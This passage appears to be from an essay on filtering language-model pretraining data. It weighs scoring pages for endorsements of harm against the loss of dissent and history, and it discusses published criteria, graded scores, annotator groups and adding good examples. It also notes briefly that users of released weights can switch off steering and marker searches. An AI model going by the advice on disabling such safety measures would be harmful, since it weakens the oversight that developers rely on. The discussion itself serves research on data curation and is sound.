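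Such a mistake is also harder to correct than one on social media. A user whose post disappears can notice and appeal, but the author of a web page cannot know that a developer left it out of a corpus. If many developers use the same scorer, the same views could disappear from many models.

Keeping everything that existing filters pass does not avoid the problem, because quality filters already favour impersonal essays over first-person accounts and toxicity classifiers penalise the names of minorities. A judge that takes context into account might make fewer such mistakes than a word list. A developer can check this by comparing the judge's error rates on different dialects and political positions.

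People who support scoring can offer several safeguards. The simplest is to publish the criteria, which lets outsiders object to the example about the government. The criteria should not treat political or religious content as harmful in itself.

Graded scores let a developer match the response to the evidence, for example by removing only pages that clearly praise a massacre, labelling the less certain ones and leaving the rest alone. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal because the page stays in the corpus, although the model still learns to avoid writing like it. Grades help only if they measure one thing. If swearing, religion and threats all add to the same score, a developer can't tell why a page got a 3.

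A developer can also ask several groups of annotators and record each group's answers separately. In a simple majority vote on the toast to lantern night, the Vellish would be outvoted. If groups with different politics all read a page as approval, the developer has a strong case for acting on it. If they disagree, the developer can label the page as disputed. This reduces the influence of any one viewpoint but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to choose the groups, and hostile annotators could block a correct label by pretending not to understand the page.

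The last alternative is to add good examples instead of removing bad ones, which worked well for Tice and colleagues with text about AI. The developer doesn't have to delete anyone's page or work out what an author secretly meant, but must choose which conduct the new examples present as good. Few people would object to an article about ethics that condemns the fire, but an article about immigration or abortion would revive the dispute over viewpoint.

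### Where the sides really differ

Part of the disagreement is about whether a model needs to read endorsements of harm to recognise and reject them. The medical experiment suggests that developers can remove a subject with little loss of other abilities, and the 4chan experiment suggests that removing toxic text makes a model harder to correct. Both findings could be right, because neither experiment tested polite endorsement. An experiment could settle this by varying only the polite endorsements in a corpus and then giving every model the same safety training.

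The choice also depends on who will control the finished model. A company that runs its own model can apply steering or a search for the marker to every answer. If it releases the weights, users can switch both off, and the model may then be worse than one that never read the text, as the untreated 4chan model was. The case for removal is therefore stronger for open models, provided that the scorer finds the right pages.

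The remaining disagreement is over whether it is worse to lose honest history and dissent or to keep endorsements of harm. People who think scattered endorsements can change a model's character will accept some of that loss to remove them, while people who think later training will correct most of the damage will not. Better measurements could show how many pages of each kind a policy removes or keeps, but they could not settle how many dissidents' essays it is worth losing to remove one defence of a massacre.
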